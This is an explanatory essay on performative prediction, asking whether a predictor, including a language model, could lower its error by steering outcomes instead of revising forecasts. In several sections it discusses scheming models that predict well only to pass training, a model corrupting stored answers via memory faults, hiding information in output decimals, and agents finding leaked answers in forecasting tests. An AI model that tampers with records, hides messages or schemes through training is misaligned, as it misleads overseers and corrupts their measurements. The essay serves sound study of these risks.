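# Can a predictor reduce its error by changing the world instead of its forecasts?

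## Two ways to make forecasts and data agree

A predictor is a person or machine that forecasts a piece of data, such as tomorrow's temperature, the next word of a text, or whether a borrower will repay a loan. People usually judge a predictor by its error, the gap between the forecast and what then happens. A predictor can reduce its error by changing its forecasts or, at least in principle, by changing what happens.

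In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that altered the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of later research, and add that machine learning theory (the theory of building programs that improve by adjusting to data) left out this kind of feedback until recently. The same feedback now raises the question of whether an AI system trained only to predict would come to influence events to make them easier to predict. Researchers disagree, partly because they have different kinds of training in mind.

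A baker forecasts sales of 40 loaves and sells 30. For the next day, she can lower her forecast to 30, or she can keep it at 40 and cut the price enough to sell ten more loaves. Either way the forecast and sales agree, and someone who saw only the next day's two numbers could not tell which she had done.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew the contrast with two lists in her book *Intention* (1957). In the version of her example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, a man shops for groceries from a list his wife has given him, while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his cart. At the checkout the two lists contain the same items, but the men would correct a mismatch between list and cart differently. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains that the detective would change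 his list, while the shopper would change what is in the cart. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, because the detective has to make his words fit the world and the shopper has to make the world fit the words.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups predictions with the detective's list and commands with the shopper's. This distinction concerns where the mistake lies when words and facts disagree, not how they came to agree. An employee who hears "You'll be more punctual in the future" may not know whether her boss is making a prediction, giving an order or threatening her. If she starts arriving on time because of it, the sentence comes true whichever the boss meant. A numerical score measures only the size of a mismatch, so it improves by the same amount whether somebody corrects the list or changes what is in the basket.

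### Loss, training and deployment

In machine learning, the forecaster is a model, a formula that uses adjustable numbers called parameters to turn an input into a forecast. A bank's model might take an applicant's income and payment history and return a probability that the applicant will default. Researchers write θ for the set of parameters, and often for the model itself.

The loss measures how far predictions are from the data. One common choice is squared error. If a model gives an event the probability p, its loss is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it does not, so a forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. A single case is weak evidence of how good a model is, and people want a model to have a low average loss over all the cases it will meet. The data distribution, D, describes how often each kind of case occurs. The risk of model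 θ, written Risk(θ, D), is its average loss over that distribution.

Training is the search for parameters with low risk. The standard method is gradient descent. A computer starts with initial parameters, calculates which small change to each would lower the loss on a batch of data, makes those changes, and repeats, often millions of times. Deployment comes afterward, when people use the model on cases whose outcomes nobody yet knows.

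Textbook theory assumes that deploying a model does not change the data distribution D. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction*, the paper that founded the field. In their opening example, a bank's model estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. They call predictions that influence outcomes in this way performative, and they write D(θ) for the data distribution that results from deploying model θ. The relevant measure of a deployed model is then its performative risk, PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is its average loss on the distribution it produces.

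The notation simplifies by assuming that the data depend only on the model now in use. Real data also drift for reasons unrelated to any forecast, and people may remember last year's model. The simple version is still enough to separate the two routes.

### Learning and steering

Suppose that model φ is in use today, so that today's data come from D(φ), and that someone is thinking of replacing it with model θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the performative risk of the new model as a sum:

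PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning means lowering the term before the bracket, which is the loss the new model would have if the data stayed as they are. Steering means making the bracket negative, where the bracket is the change in the new model's loss when the data move from the old distribution to the one the new model causes. For example, an online store is learning when it discovers what its customers like, and steering when it pushes them toward purchases that better suit its own objectives.

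Hardt and Mendler-Dünner correctly call the equation a tautology, because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. It therefore holds for every model and is not enough on its own to predict what any model will do. "Steering" here means a difference between two averages and does not imply a plan or motive.

Influence does not always help, either. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it, so the bracket is positive and the forecast is less accurate than if it had been kept secret. On a video site, influence has the opposite effect. If the site's model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the site displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

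### A worked example

Let a forecaster publish a probability p that a charity's fundraising drive will reach its target, and suppose that donors like to back a winner. The published forecast makes the true probability of success

q = 0.3 + 0.5p

The drive's probability of success is 0.3 + 0.5 × the forecast, so it rises from 0.3 when the forecast is 0 to 0.8 when the forecast is 1. A forecast of 0.6 is self-consistent because it makes the probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and economists proved in the 1950s that at least one exists whenever outcomes respond continuously to forecasts.

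The expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². For the forecast of 0.6, this is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. For the forecast of 1, the squared error is 0 in the eight cases out of ten in which the drive succeeds and 1 in the other two, so the expected squared error is 0.20. The overconfident forecast therefore has the lower expected error, although it is off by 20 percentage points and the forecast of 0.6 is exactly right.

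If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true probability is q, the expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. The second comes from the randomness of the event itself, so it remains even when the forecast equals the true probability. It is largest when q is 1/2 and zero when q is 0 or 1.

| Forecast p | True probability q | Miss, (p − q)² | Remaining chance, q(1 − q) | Expected loss |
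|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

By forecasting 1, the forecaster accepts a miss of 0.04 in exchange for a more predictable event. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split gives the same result. Let φ be the forecast of 0.6 and θ the forecast of 1. If the drive's chances had stayed at 0.6, forecasting 1 would have had an expected error of 0.40, so the learning term worsens from 0.24 to 0.40. Steering contributes 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. Learning therefore adds 0.16 to the error and steering removes 0.20, for a net reduction of 0.04.

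The gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance depends on how strongly people respond to the forecast. With a slope of exactly 0.5, the squared terms cancel and the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. A weaker response usually gives a smaller gap. Perdomo and colleagues work through a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on an observable feature, with strength μ, and partly on the model's own forecast, with strength ε. When the feature favors heads, the model forecasts ½ + θ and the true chance is ½ + μ + εθ. The self-consistent choice is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the choice with the lowest loss is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the self-consistent forecast is about 0.64, but the lowest loss comes from forecasting 0.75, when the true chance is 0.675. Forecasting 0.75 instead of the self-consistent value reduces the expected loss by about 0.005.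 Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, showed that the best-scoring forecast usually differs from the self-consistent one under other scoring rules too, not only squared error.

At the other extreme, the event follows the forecast almost completely. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) constructs a world in which the true probability is always 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. No single forecast can match the probability it produces, but a forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average. Those forecasts have an expected squared error of about 0.25, nearly the worst possible in that world, while always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 gives an error of only 0.01.

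Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such a setting has to both steer outcomes and forecast them accurately. That follows if "good" means a low loss. But in this construction the loss is the same whether the event almost never happens or almost always does. If the event is a bank run, depositors will prefer that it almost never happens.

This kind of influence is also hard to detect afterward. Perdomo points out that outcomes under a well-calibrated performative forecast look the same as they would if the forecaster were very good but had no effect on them. An auditor who checked the fundraising records would find forecasts of 0.6 and a success rate of 60 percent. To discover that the forecast affected the outcomes, the auditor would need to know what happens under a different forecast.

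### Readers, separate acts and records

The notation D(θ) covers everything that happens between deploying a model and receiving new data. This can include at least three different things, and conflating them leads to mistakes in arguments about steering.

Sometimes a forecast changes the event because people read it and react. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a crowd leaving a concert with the same navigation app, which directs everyone to a small road that stops being the fastest as soon as they take the advice. Some institutions want people to react. Several American school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help, hoping the predictions will turn out to be wrong. A forecaster can influence events in this way through the forecast alone, if somebody reads it and cares about it.

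A forecaster may also influence the event through an action separate from the forecast. The baker who cuts her prices does this, and her customers don't need to hear her prediction. The bank in Perdomo and colleagues' example is a mixed case. The applicant may see only the interest rate, which the bank sets, and the rate rather than the forecast makes repayment harder. Because the rate is distinct from the forecast, the bank can record it and give it to the model as an input. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that predicting default conditional on the interest rate might solve this part of the problem. To take a separate action itself, a model would need some means of acting besides its forecasts, such as money to spend or messages to send.

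Record tampering changes the measurement of an event but not the event itself. If the baker sells 30 loaves and writes 40 in the ledger, her forecast of 40 has no error according to the ledger. The research on performative prediction contains little about forecasters who do this. The closest behavior it covers is people gaming a model that makes predictions about them. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family who learn that the number of books in a household helps to predict a student's success, and who then buy books, though the student may be no better prepared. Unlike the baker, the family changes an input to the forecast rather than the recorded outcome, and has no interest in the forecaster's score.

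A loss calculated from recorded outcomes falls by the same amount in each of these cases, but the consequences and remedies differ. Keeping a forecast secret stops readers from reacting to it but doesn't prevent a price cut. Neither secrecy nor a ban on outside action protects a ledger that the forecaster can edit.

### Whether steering pays, whether training finds it, whether the system can do it

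In the fundraising example, steering would lower the loss. We can work this out from the donors' behavior and squared error without knowing how the forecaster learns, so we can't conclude from it that training would lead a model to forecast 1.

A forecaster who starts at 0 and each year publishes the success rate that the previous forecast produced will publish 0, 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, approaching 0.6. Gradient descent can also stop at 0.6 if it treats the success rate q as fixed, because the slope of the expected loss is then 2(p − q), which is zero there. The slope of the full performative risk, which includes the effect of p on q, is −0.1 everywhere, so a method that followed it would raise the forecast to 1. In the repeated gradient descent that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, each step uses data from the currently deployed model and leaves out how the next model would shift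 those data. Other procedures compare models by their results after deployment, which include each model's effect on the data. Whether training would lead a predictor to steer outcomes therefore depends on the procedure, even when the world and the loss are the same.

To steer, a predictor must also be able to affect events. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished between private predictions, which have no effect on events, and public ones, which can have one. A model whose forecasts nobody sees cannot attract donors, even if doing so would greatly reduce its loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure a firm's ability to steer by its performative power, which is roughly the largest average change it can cause in people's data through the actions open to it. Under certain regularity conditions, the best steering model's advantage over a model that only learns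 is at most a constant times this power. A firm with no performative power can only learn, much as a small seller has to accept the market price.

The bound is only an upper limit, and the actual gain may be much smaller. But it shows why the same model could steer outcomes in one setting and not in another. A traffic service with millions of users can shift traffic by changing its forecasts, and it loses some of that ability when a competitor takes some of its drivers. Tampering with records requires access to the records instead. The baker who falsifies her ledger only needs to be able to write in it, and doesn't need any influence over her customers.

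## The view that training on fixed data gives no reason to change the world

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out as predictors. Pretraining, the first stage of their training, adjusts them to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. The text is already stored when training starts, so the next word of a news story from 2015 stays the same whatever the model outputs. Several researchers conclude that this kind of training gives a model no reason to change the world, even if doing so would lower its prediction error in some other setting.

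### The missing term in the gradient

The argument starts from what gradient descent calculates. Suppose that a model with one parameter θ gives an event the probability p, and that the stored record y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared error is (p − y)². A small change in θ changes the forecast, which changes the error, so the slope is

2(p − y) × dp/dθ

If the forecast could also change the outcome, the full slope of the error would need another term, because the parameter would affect the forecast, the forecast would affect the outcome, and the outcome would affect the error. With a stored record, that term is zero because the recorded outcome y is a constant.

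Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, worked out the general case. Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on a data point z, and D_θ(z) for how often that data point occurs when model θ is in use. The gradient of the performative risk then has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ) D_θ(z) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) ∇D_θ(z) dz

The left integral measures how the losses change with the model when the data are held fixed. The right integral measures how the data change with the model when the losses are held fixed, so this part would reward steering. If the data come from a file, D does not depend on θ and the right integral is zero.

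In the fundraising example, the loss still has a slope of −0.1 at the self-consistent forecast of 0.6, all of it from the right-hand integral. For a model trained on records of past fundraising drives, 60 percent of which succeeded, the slope would consist of only the left-hand integral, and the model would settle at 0.6.

Repeated gradient descent, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced, leaves out the steering part of the gradient even when the forecast affects the event. Izzo and colleagues had to design a separate algorithm to include it. The algorithm deploys a series of models, records how the data changed as the parameters changed, and estimates the steering part from the differences. Nobody is going to add this part by accident, because the estimate needs at least as many earlier deployments as the model has parameters. A language model with a billion parameters would need a billion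 deployments.

Pretraining on old text therefore has two separate safeguards. The model cannot change the stored data, and even if it could, ordinary gradient descent would not include that effect when computing the gradient.

### Answers that are already fixed

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes bases the same argument on timing. He calls a guess about something that has already happened a postdiction. A language model's guess at a hidden word is a postdiction because the word already exists. The answer is "already locked in", so training gives the model no incentive to manipulate it.

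In his contrasting example, a passenger boards a train at 8:00 and predicts that it will arrive before its scheduled time of 9:00. It arrives at 9:15. To learn from this as a prediction, she would have to recall what she knew at 8:00 and ask what she should have concluded from it instead. Byrnes considers this rare. Superforecasters and unusually good investors do it, but hindsight bias suggests that most people do it poorly at best. Brains and language models mostly learn from postdictions, and become good at prediction in the process.

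The delay matters because the passenger could affect the outcome during it. If she had some influence over the driver, she could use it between 8:00 and 9:15, and a learner that adjusted its 8:00 thinking to reduce the 9:15 error might learn to do so. There is no such interval when the task is to predict a hidden word in fixed text.

One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out, though, that timing matters only as a proxy for whether the learner can influence the outcome. An ordinary passenger cannot affect the arrival time, so she can safely learn from her real predictions. Conversely, an old record is not fixed if the learner can alter it. Byrnes considers "row-hammering", in which a program reads parts of a computer's memory so intensively that neighboring bits flip. A model whose calculations happened to do this could tamper with the record by changing the stored answer.

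The method of calculating the gradient matters here. One method is to change each parameter slightly and rerun the whole program to see whether the score improves, which takes 1,000,001 runs for a million parameters. If one of the changes improved the score by corrupting the stored answer, training would reinforce that change. Backpropagation, the standard method, instead calculates the gradient from the program's intended operations in one forward pass and one backward pass. Those operations don't include memory faults, so a model that began corrupting the answer by chance would be as likely to lose that behavior as to keep it. Byrnes calls this an improvement but not a complete solution.

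### Looking ahead without steering

Language models look ahead, which is easy to confuse with steering. A model predicts the next move in the record of a chess game better if it works out how the opponent could reply. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) separates three properties that people had been calling myopia. A cognitively myopic model does not consider the future at all, a value-myopic model aims only for accuracy on its next prediction, and a consequence-blind model chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. According to janus, pretraining encourages models to consider the future and to give up some accuracy now for more accuracy later, but pretraining is still consequence-blind.

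The trade between present and later accuracy comes from the design of the transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer stores intermediate results at every token, and its calculations at later tokens can read them. After the words "The Eiffel Tower", for instance, models retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is" and the location is no help in predicting it. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, show where this comes from by splitting up the gradient for the calculation at position i:

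∇ℓᵢ + Σ ∇ℓⱼ, summed over all later positions j

The calculation at each token is thus used both to predict the next token and to prepare for later ones, and these two uses may conflict. Monea and colleagues tested this by giving models an extra calculation after every token, so that one could be used for preparation and the other for prediction. In their largest model, with about 1.7 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.458 to 2.390. A comparison model with the same extra calculation but no separation of the two uses reached 2.410. Most of the reduction therefore came from the extra calculation, and about 0.02 came from separating the two uses.

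Preparation matters much more than that. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained very small transformers on children's stories and blocked the part of the gradient that comes from later positions. This raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so the typical probability given to the correct token fell from about 8 percent to about 4 percent. But not all look-ahead is preparation. In Gemma 2, a language model from Google, features that mostly served later predictions were less useful for decoding upcoming tokens than features that served the next prediction. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that models can anticipate later words mainly because neighboring predictions need similar information, rather than because of implicit planning.

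In all these experiments the text is fixed. Each later loss compares a forecast with a word that was in the file from the start, so a model can lower that loss by preparing better but not by changing the word to one that is easier to predict.

Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote the work on scoring rules in the previous section, made this precise with a toy model in a comment on janus's essay. Each training example has an input x and two targets, z₁ followed by z₂. A component f turns x into an internal summary. Another component, g₁, predicts z₁ from the summary, and a third, g₂, predicts z₂ from the summary and z₁. During training, g₂ receives the true z₁ from the data, not g₁'s prediction.

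Gradient descent adjusts g₁ to reduce the error on z₁, g₂ to reduce the error on z₂, and f to reduce both. If f has limited capacity, training may make the model less accurate on z₁ in order to make it more accurate on z₂. In this sense the model prepares for the later prediction.

Suppose that z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but is a fair coin flip when z₁ is 1, and that the two values of z₁ are equally common. The model's loss would be lower if z₁ were always 0. With squared error, the accurate forecast of 0.5 for z₁ has an expected loss of 0.25, and the best forecasts of z₂ have an average loss of 0.125, for a total of 0.375. If g₁ always output 0, its loss would rise to 0.5. The loss on z₂ would still be 0.125, because g₂ would still receive the true z₁, so the total would be 0.625. But if the output determined the recorded value of z₁, an output of 0 would make z₁ equal to 0, and both losses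 would be zero. The two cases differ only in whether the output affects the data.

Oesterheld also asks whether g₁ might hide information in its output to help g₂. Let z₁ be the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ the eleventh, 89, and suppose that g₂ is too weak to calculate Fibonacci numbers. If g₁ output 55.0000000000034, g₂ could extract the previous Fibonacci number, 34, from the decimals and add it to 55. Training would not produce this trick, since g₂ never receives the output of g₁, and the extra decimals slightly increase the error on z₁. If training did pass the output of g₁ to g₂, it would push the shared component f to make g₁'s outputs helpful to g₂, unless the programmers blocked that part of the gradient.

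Pretraining follows the version in which g₂ receives the true z₁. When a language model predicts the tenth word of a sentence, its input is the nine words the author wrote, not its own guesses, so its predictions don't change the text that follows. A commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes a common belief that a model will choose words that make the rest of a text more predictable, even if other words are more likely. Such a model might predict "ha" too often, because "ha" tends to be followed by more "ha"s. In pretraining, this would make it less accurate on the current word without making later words easier to predict.

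### Forecasters tested on the past

The same reasoning applies to many AI systems that forecast elections, prices and official statistics. Researchers often test them on past events because questions about the future can take months to resolve.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 to AI agents, language models that can use tools such as a search engine. The agents moved through the period one simulated day at a time, searched articles published up to that day, and revised their forecasts on 330 questions. All the events came after the models' training data ended. The best agent, GPT 5.5, gave its highest probability to the correct answer on 25 percent of the questions, and several others scored worse than if they had made no forecasts. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting partly because the agents' actions could not change the events,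 which let the researchers replay the real news without simulating how the world would have reacted.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) posed 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. One was whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed 0.6 percent. The quarter had ended by July 1, and the statistics office published the figure on August 13, before the agents took the test. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the five leading models scored 57 to 58. On the 54 questions with a matching market on the betting site Polymarket, the best three did slightly better than the market price.

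An agent in such a test can still lower its error improperly by finding the answer, which makes its score misleading but doesn't affect the event itself. Wang and colleagues used a separate language model to screen about 300,000 web pages for information from after the forecast date, and the model withheld 16 percent of them. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecaster on 400 resolved questions with four layers of protection against such information, and an audit still found it in about 1.5 percent of the search results that got through.

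Resolved questions give a stronger guarantee than the gradient argument. That argument depends on backpropagation, so it does not cover a forecaster trained by trial and error, which reinforces whatever improves the score. But when a question is already resolved, no attempt to influence the event can improve the score. Proper scoring rules also reward honest forecasts when the forecast does not affect the outcome, and resolved questions meet this condition exactly.

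The guarantee covers the events but not everything the agent works with. Agents in *FutureSim* chose what to search for and wrote their own notes. Goel and colleagues saw some of them treat their old notes as established facts and become overconfident. The agents also chose which questions to answer, and one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, made forecasts on only 37 percent.

These tests also cannot show what a forecaster would do if it could influence events. A system that would exploit its influence gets the same score on past events as one that would ignore it. Models that trade in live markets provide more direct evidence, and a later section covers them.

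### Whether the trained model is a pure predictor

Even if training never rewards a model for changing the world, the finished model might do so for some other reason. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) examine how people could safely use a powerful predictor. They explicitly assume that it chooses each output to be the best prediction possible, not to make later predictions easier. Such a predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, although it might predict that someone else would.

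They treat this as an assumption because other kinds of model could do equally well in training. For example, an agent that maximizes its long-run accuracy would make a poor forecast today if that made tomorrow's forecasts easier. On stored text this agent gains nothing from a poor forecast, so it behaves just like the pure predictor. Hubinger and colleagues observe that the training data contain no cases in which the model's forecast influenced the outcome, and none in which it should have but did not. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes a model for taking its influence into account. The model's behavior once it has influence depends on how it generalizes.

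This is a gap in the argument, and the disagreement about how to fill it is mostly about simplicity. Hubinger and colleagues think that gradient descent is more likely to find a pure predictor than a schemer, which is a model that has some other goal and predicts well only to get through training. Their reason is that the goal of predicting the next token takes very little information to specify once a model has a good representation of the world. A schemer may be the simpler solution when the goal is something like satisfying human preferences, which take a lot of information to specify. They also note that information about its own situation helps a model only slightly in pretraining, though they expect it to become useful eventually.

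Byrnes adds that a model that cannot plan actions in the real world should be simpler than one that can, and would predict stored text just as well. A commenter on his essay replied that the ability may require nothing extra, because predicting people already requires a model to represent plans and search through strategies. Byrnes disagreed, but called his view that training would not produce such planning a low-confidence hunch. Neither offered an experiment to settle the question. The gradient argument shows that pretraining does not push a model toward steering the world, which removes the most obvious reason to expect steering, but it does not rule out that a model learns to steer anyway.

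### When outputs start to have consequences

Most language models go through further training after pretraining, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the developer's program assigns it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A later commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points to o1, which OpenAI trained this way to reason in writing before answering. Each token o1 writes becomes part of its input, so a token can earn reward through its effect on later tokens. The commenter concludes that o1's training is not consequence-blind.

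That is correct, but the consequences may be limited. If the task is a mathematics problem with a stored solution, the model can influence its later reasoning but not the problem or the stored solution. If it acts on live websites or talks to people during training, its outputs can earn reward by affecting much more of the world.

Hubinger and colleagues also worry that reinforcement learning could turn the machinery a model uses to predict people's plans into machinery for making its own. They consider it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after such training. Byrnes limits his claim even more. He wants to use a predictor as one component of a larger system that plans and acts, and he expects the whole system to be dangerous by default.

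The other limit that janus grants is that language models write a growing share of training data. This does not restore the missing term within a single training run, because text from an older model is as fixed as text from a person. But the data now depend on how such models behave, and janus finds it unclear what a model should output when it is in effect predicting itself.

Byrnes uses an imaginary stock forecaster to show that a system can drift into self-fulfilling forecasts even though every update uses a price that is already fixed and none rewards it for moving the market. People secretly watch its forecasts and buy the stock when it forecasts a rise, which pushes the price up. When it forecasts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against stocks. Its forecasts of a rise are therefore seldom wrong, while its forecasts of a fall often are, and it gradually stops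 forecasting falls. Byrnes suggests not using the forecasts until training is over, not acting on them in ways that affect the forecaster's later data, or giving the forecaster data on the purchases so that it can learn what made the price rise.

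## The view that a predictor whose outputs return as data will pull the world toward its forecasts

The stock forecaster in Byrnes's example drifted because people acted on its forecasts and the resulting prices came back to it as training data. In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) expect something similar to happen to language models, because the text they write can end up in later models' training data. Their argument draws on active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain how animals perceive and act. According to this theory, a brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and perception and action are two ways of reducing the mismatch between the prediction and the input.

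### Free energy

Active inference measures the mismatch with a quantity called free energy. Let o be an observation, such as a signal from the body's temperature sensors, and let s be the hidden state behind it, such as the body's actual temperature. The organism has a model p, which assigns probabilities to states and observations, and a current belief q(s) about the state. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* defines free energy as

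F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the current belief is from p(s|o), the belief that Bayes's rule would give after the observation. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. The other term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is high when the model gave the observation a low probability, whether or not anyone feels surprised. Free energy is the sum of the two terms, so it is never lower than surprise. This is useful because calculating surprise exactly would mean summing over every possible hidden state, while free energy is easier to compute.

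Perception changes q, which can reduce the divergence but does not affect the surprise. The organism can lower the surprise only by acting to change o.

Suppose a hiker's brain expects a body temperature of 37 °C and her sensors read 35 °C, each with a variance of 1. Because the two are equally reliable, the best estimate under Bayes's rule is halfway between them, at 36. She can revise her belief to 36, or keep it at 37 and warm up until her sensors read 37.

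| | Belief | Reading | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 37 | 35 | 1.00 | 2.27 | 3.27 |
| After revising the belief | 36 | 35 | 0 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| After warming up instead | 37 | 37 | 0 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

Revising the belief makes it as accurate as the evidence allows, but she is still cold. Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, make the same point using the example of a person whose temperature is 39.8 °C. Someone who adapted by expecting that temperature would not live long, and would do better to see a doctor.

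### Predictions that do not give way

Whether the hiker revises or warms up depends on how firmly her brain holds the prediction. *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a paper that uses active inference to explain fatigue, expresses firmness as precision, the inverse of variance. In the simplest case, the belief changes by this rule:

new belief = old belief + [π_data / (π_prior + π_data)] × (reading − old belief)

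Here π_data is the precision of the sensors and π_prior is the precision of the existing belief. If the sensors are nine times as precise as the belief, the hiker's estimate drops from 37 to 35.2. If the belief is 99 times as precise as the sensors, the estimate drops only to 36.98, and nearly all of the error remains.

To produce action, the paper fixes the belief at 37 and uses the remaining error to drive the body. The push toward warmth is proportional to π_prior × (37 − reading), so it grows as the body gets colder and as the brain holds the prediction more firmly. Evolution could have fixed such predictions for temperature and other vital quantities. In Filan's interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit calls them fixed priors and says that without them, an active inference system would by default just try to make its surroundings more predictable.

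A common objection is that a "prediction" that ignores the evidence until the world conforms to it is really an intention, like a thermostat setting or the shopper's list in Anscombe's example. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* argues that explaining behavior requires both beliefs, which track what is probable, and desires, which track what is valuable, and that a single predictive model erases the difference. The hiker can believe that she is at 35 and want to be at 37, but one number cannot represent both at once. *Active inference and speech motor control* raises this difficulty for speaking. A prediction firm enough to move the tongue would have to override sensory feedback about the tongue's position, yet speakers use that feedback to correct themselves mid-word.

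In *Action Prevents Error*, Vance (2017) asks what determines whether an error changes the prediction or the world. Changing both at once would defeat the purpose. Suppose a hiker believes her body is at 37 degrees when it is at 35. If her belief fell to 35 while her body warmed to 37, she would be two degrees off again. Vance accepts that predictions that can't be revised could explain how the body regulates blood sugar, but not most human goals, which people revise as they go.

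Defenders of the theory reply that firmness can be learned. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark write in *Controlled Optimism* that some bodily predictions are precise from birth, while other predictions become precise through habit or are picked up from parents and peers. These other predictions can override the bodily ones, as they do in a hunger striker. Krupnik (2025) goes further in *Born to act*, arguing that the theory needs no separate category of desire because it can treat desire as an inference about which courses of action to rely on.

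Part of this dispute is about words, since a body that warms up is equally warm whether we call the target a prediction or a goal. But the objection also exposes a gap in the argument from brains to other predictors. Minimizing error does not by itself favor changing the world over revising the prediction. Something has to keep the prediction fixed, as evolution can in animals, and nothing does so in a predictor that revises everything it gets wrong.

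### The dark room

If organisms try to avoid surprise, it is puzzling that they don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* as a conversation among a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Friston answers that surprise depends on the model. The theory concerns H(s|m), the average surprise of sensory signals to an organism with model m, whereas a dark room minimizes H(s), the variability of those signals taken alone. Darkness is unsurprising to animals that evolved to live in caves, but a dark room surprises people because they expect light, food and company.

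Thornton objects that this makes the theory fit almost any behavior. He imagines four camera robots at a football stadium, all designed to minimize surprise. Each sees a pink blob in the corner of its picture. One crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. Another has a model that predicts blobs, so it does nothing. The third has a model that makes untextured color improbable, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last recognizes a pink elephant on the field and flees. Each has reduced surprise according to its own model. Friston replies that evolution, or the robots' designer, would select the model with the lowest average free energy in that environment. Clark remains unsure whether this would explain every important feature of a mind.

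Sun and Firestone later revived the puzzle by pointing out that hunger in a dark room is itself predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who could predict while lying with his eyes shut that he would get hungrier and then die. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that people are optimists who predict full stomachs, so hunger keeps producing errors until they eat. Seth, Millidge and colleagues answer instead, in *Curious Inferences* (2020), that minimizing error over the long term favors exploration, which leads people out of the room.

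The optimism reply to the dark-room problem works only if the person keeps predicting a full stomach despite evidence of hunger. Someone who learned to predict the hunger would have no error to act on. The reply therefore again relies on predictions that resist revision, and the theory gives no general reason to expect an arbitrary predictor to push the world in any particular direction. Applying the theory to language models requires examining how their outputs return to them and what, if anything, stays fixed.

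### From a model's outputs to its training data

In pretraining, a language model's loss on each token is −ln of the probability it gave that token, which has the same form as the surprise term in free energy. Training lowers it by changing the model while the text stays the same. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to perception. The comparison with action comes after deployment, when the model's outputs can affect the world of text through four paths:

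- People publish text written by the model on web pages.
- People ask the model for plans and carry them out.
- Other software takes the model's text as input.
- People learn concepts from the model and then think or write differently.

Some of the resulting text may reach a later model's training data. Until it does, training doesn't reflect the model's effect on the world. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this was mostly the situation in 2023, when developers trained a new generation about once a year and little of what a model had done fed into the next one. Filan pointed out that a chatbot does read its own words during a conversation. Kulveit agreed that this creates a feedback loop of sorts, but compared it to short-term memory, since by default it doesn't change the model's parameters.

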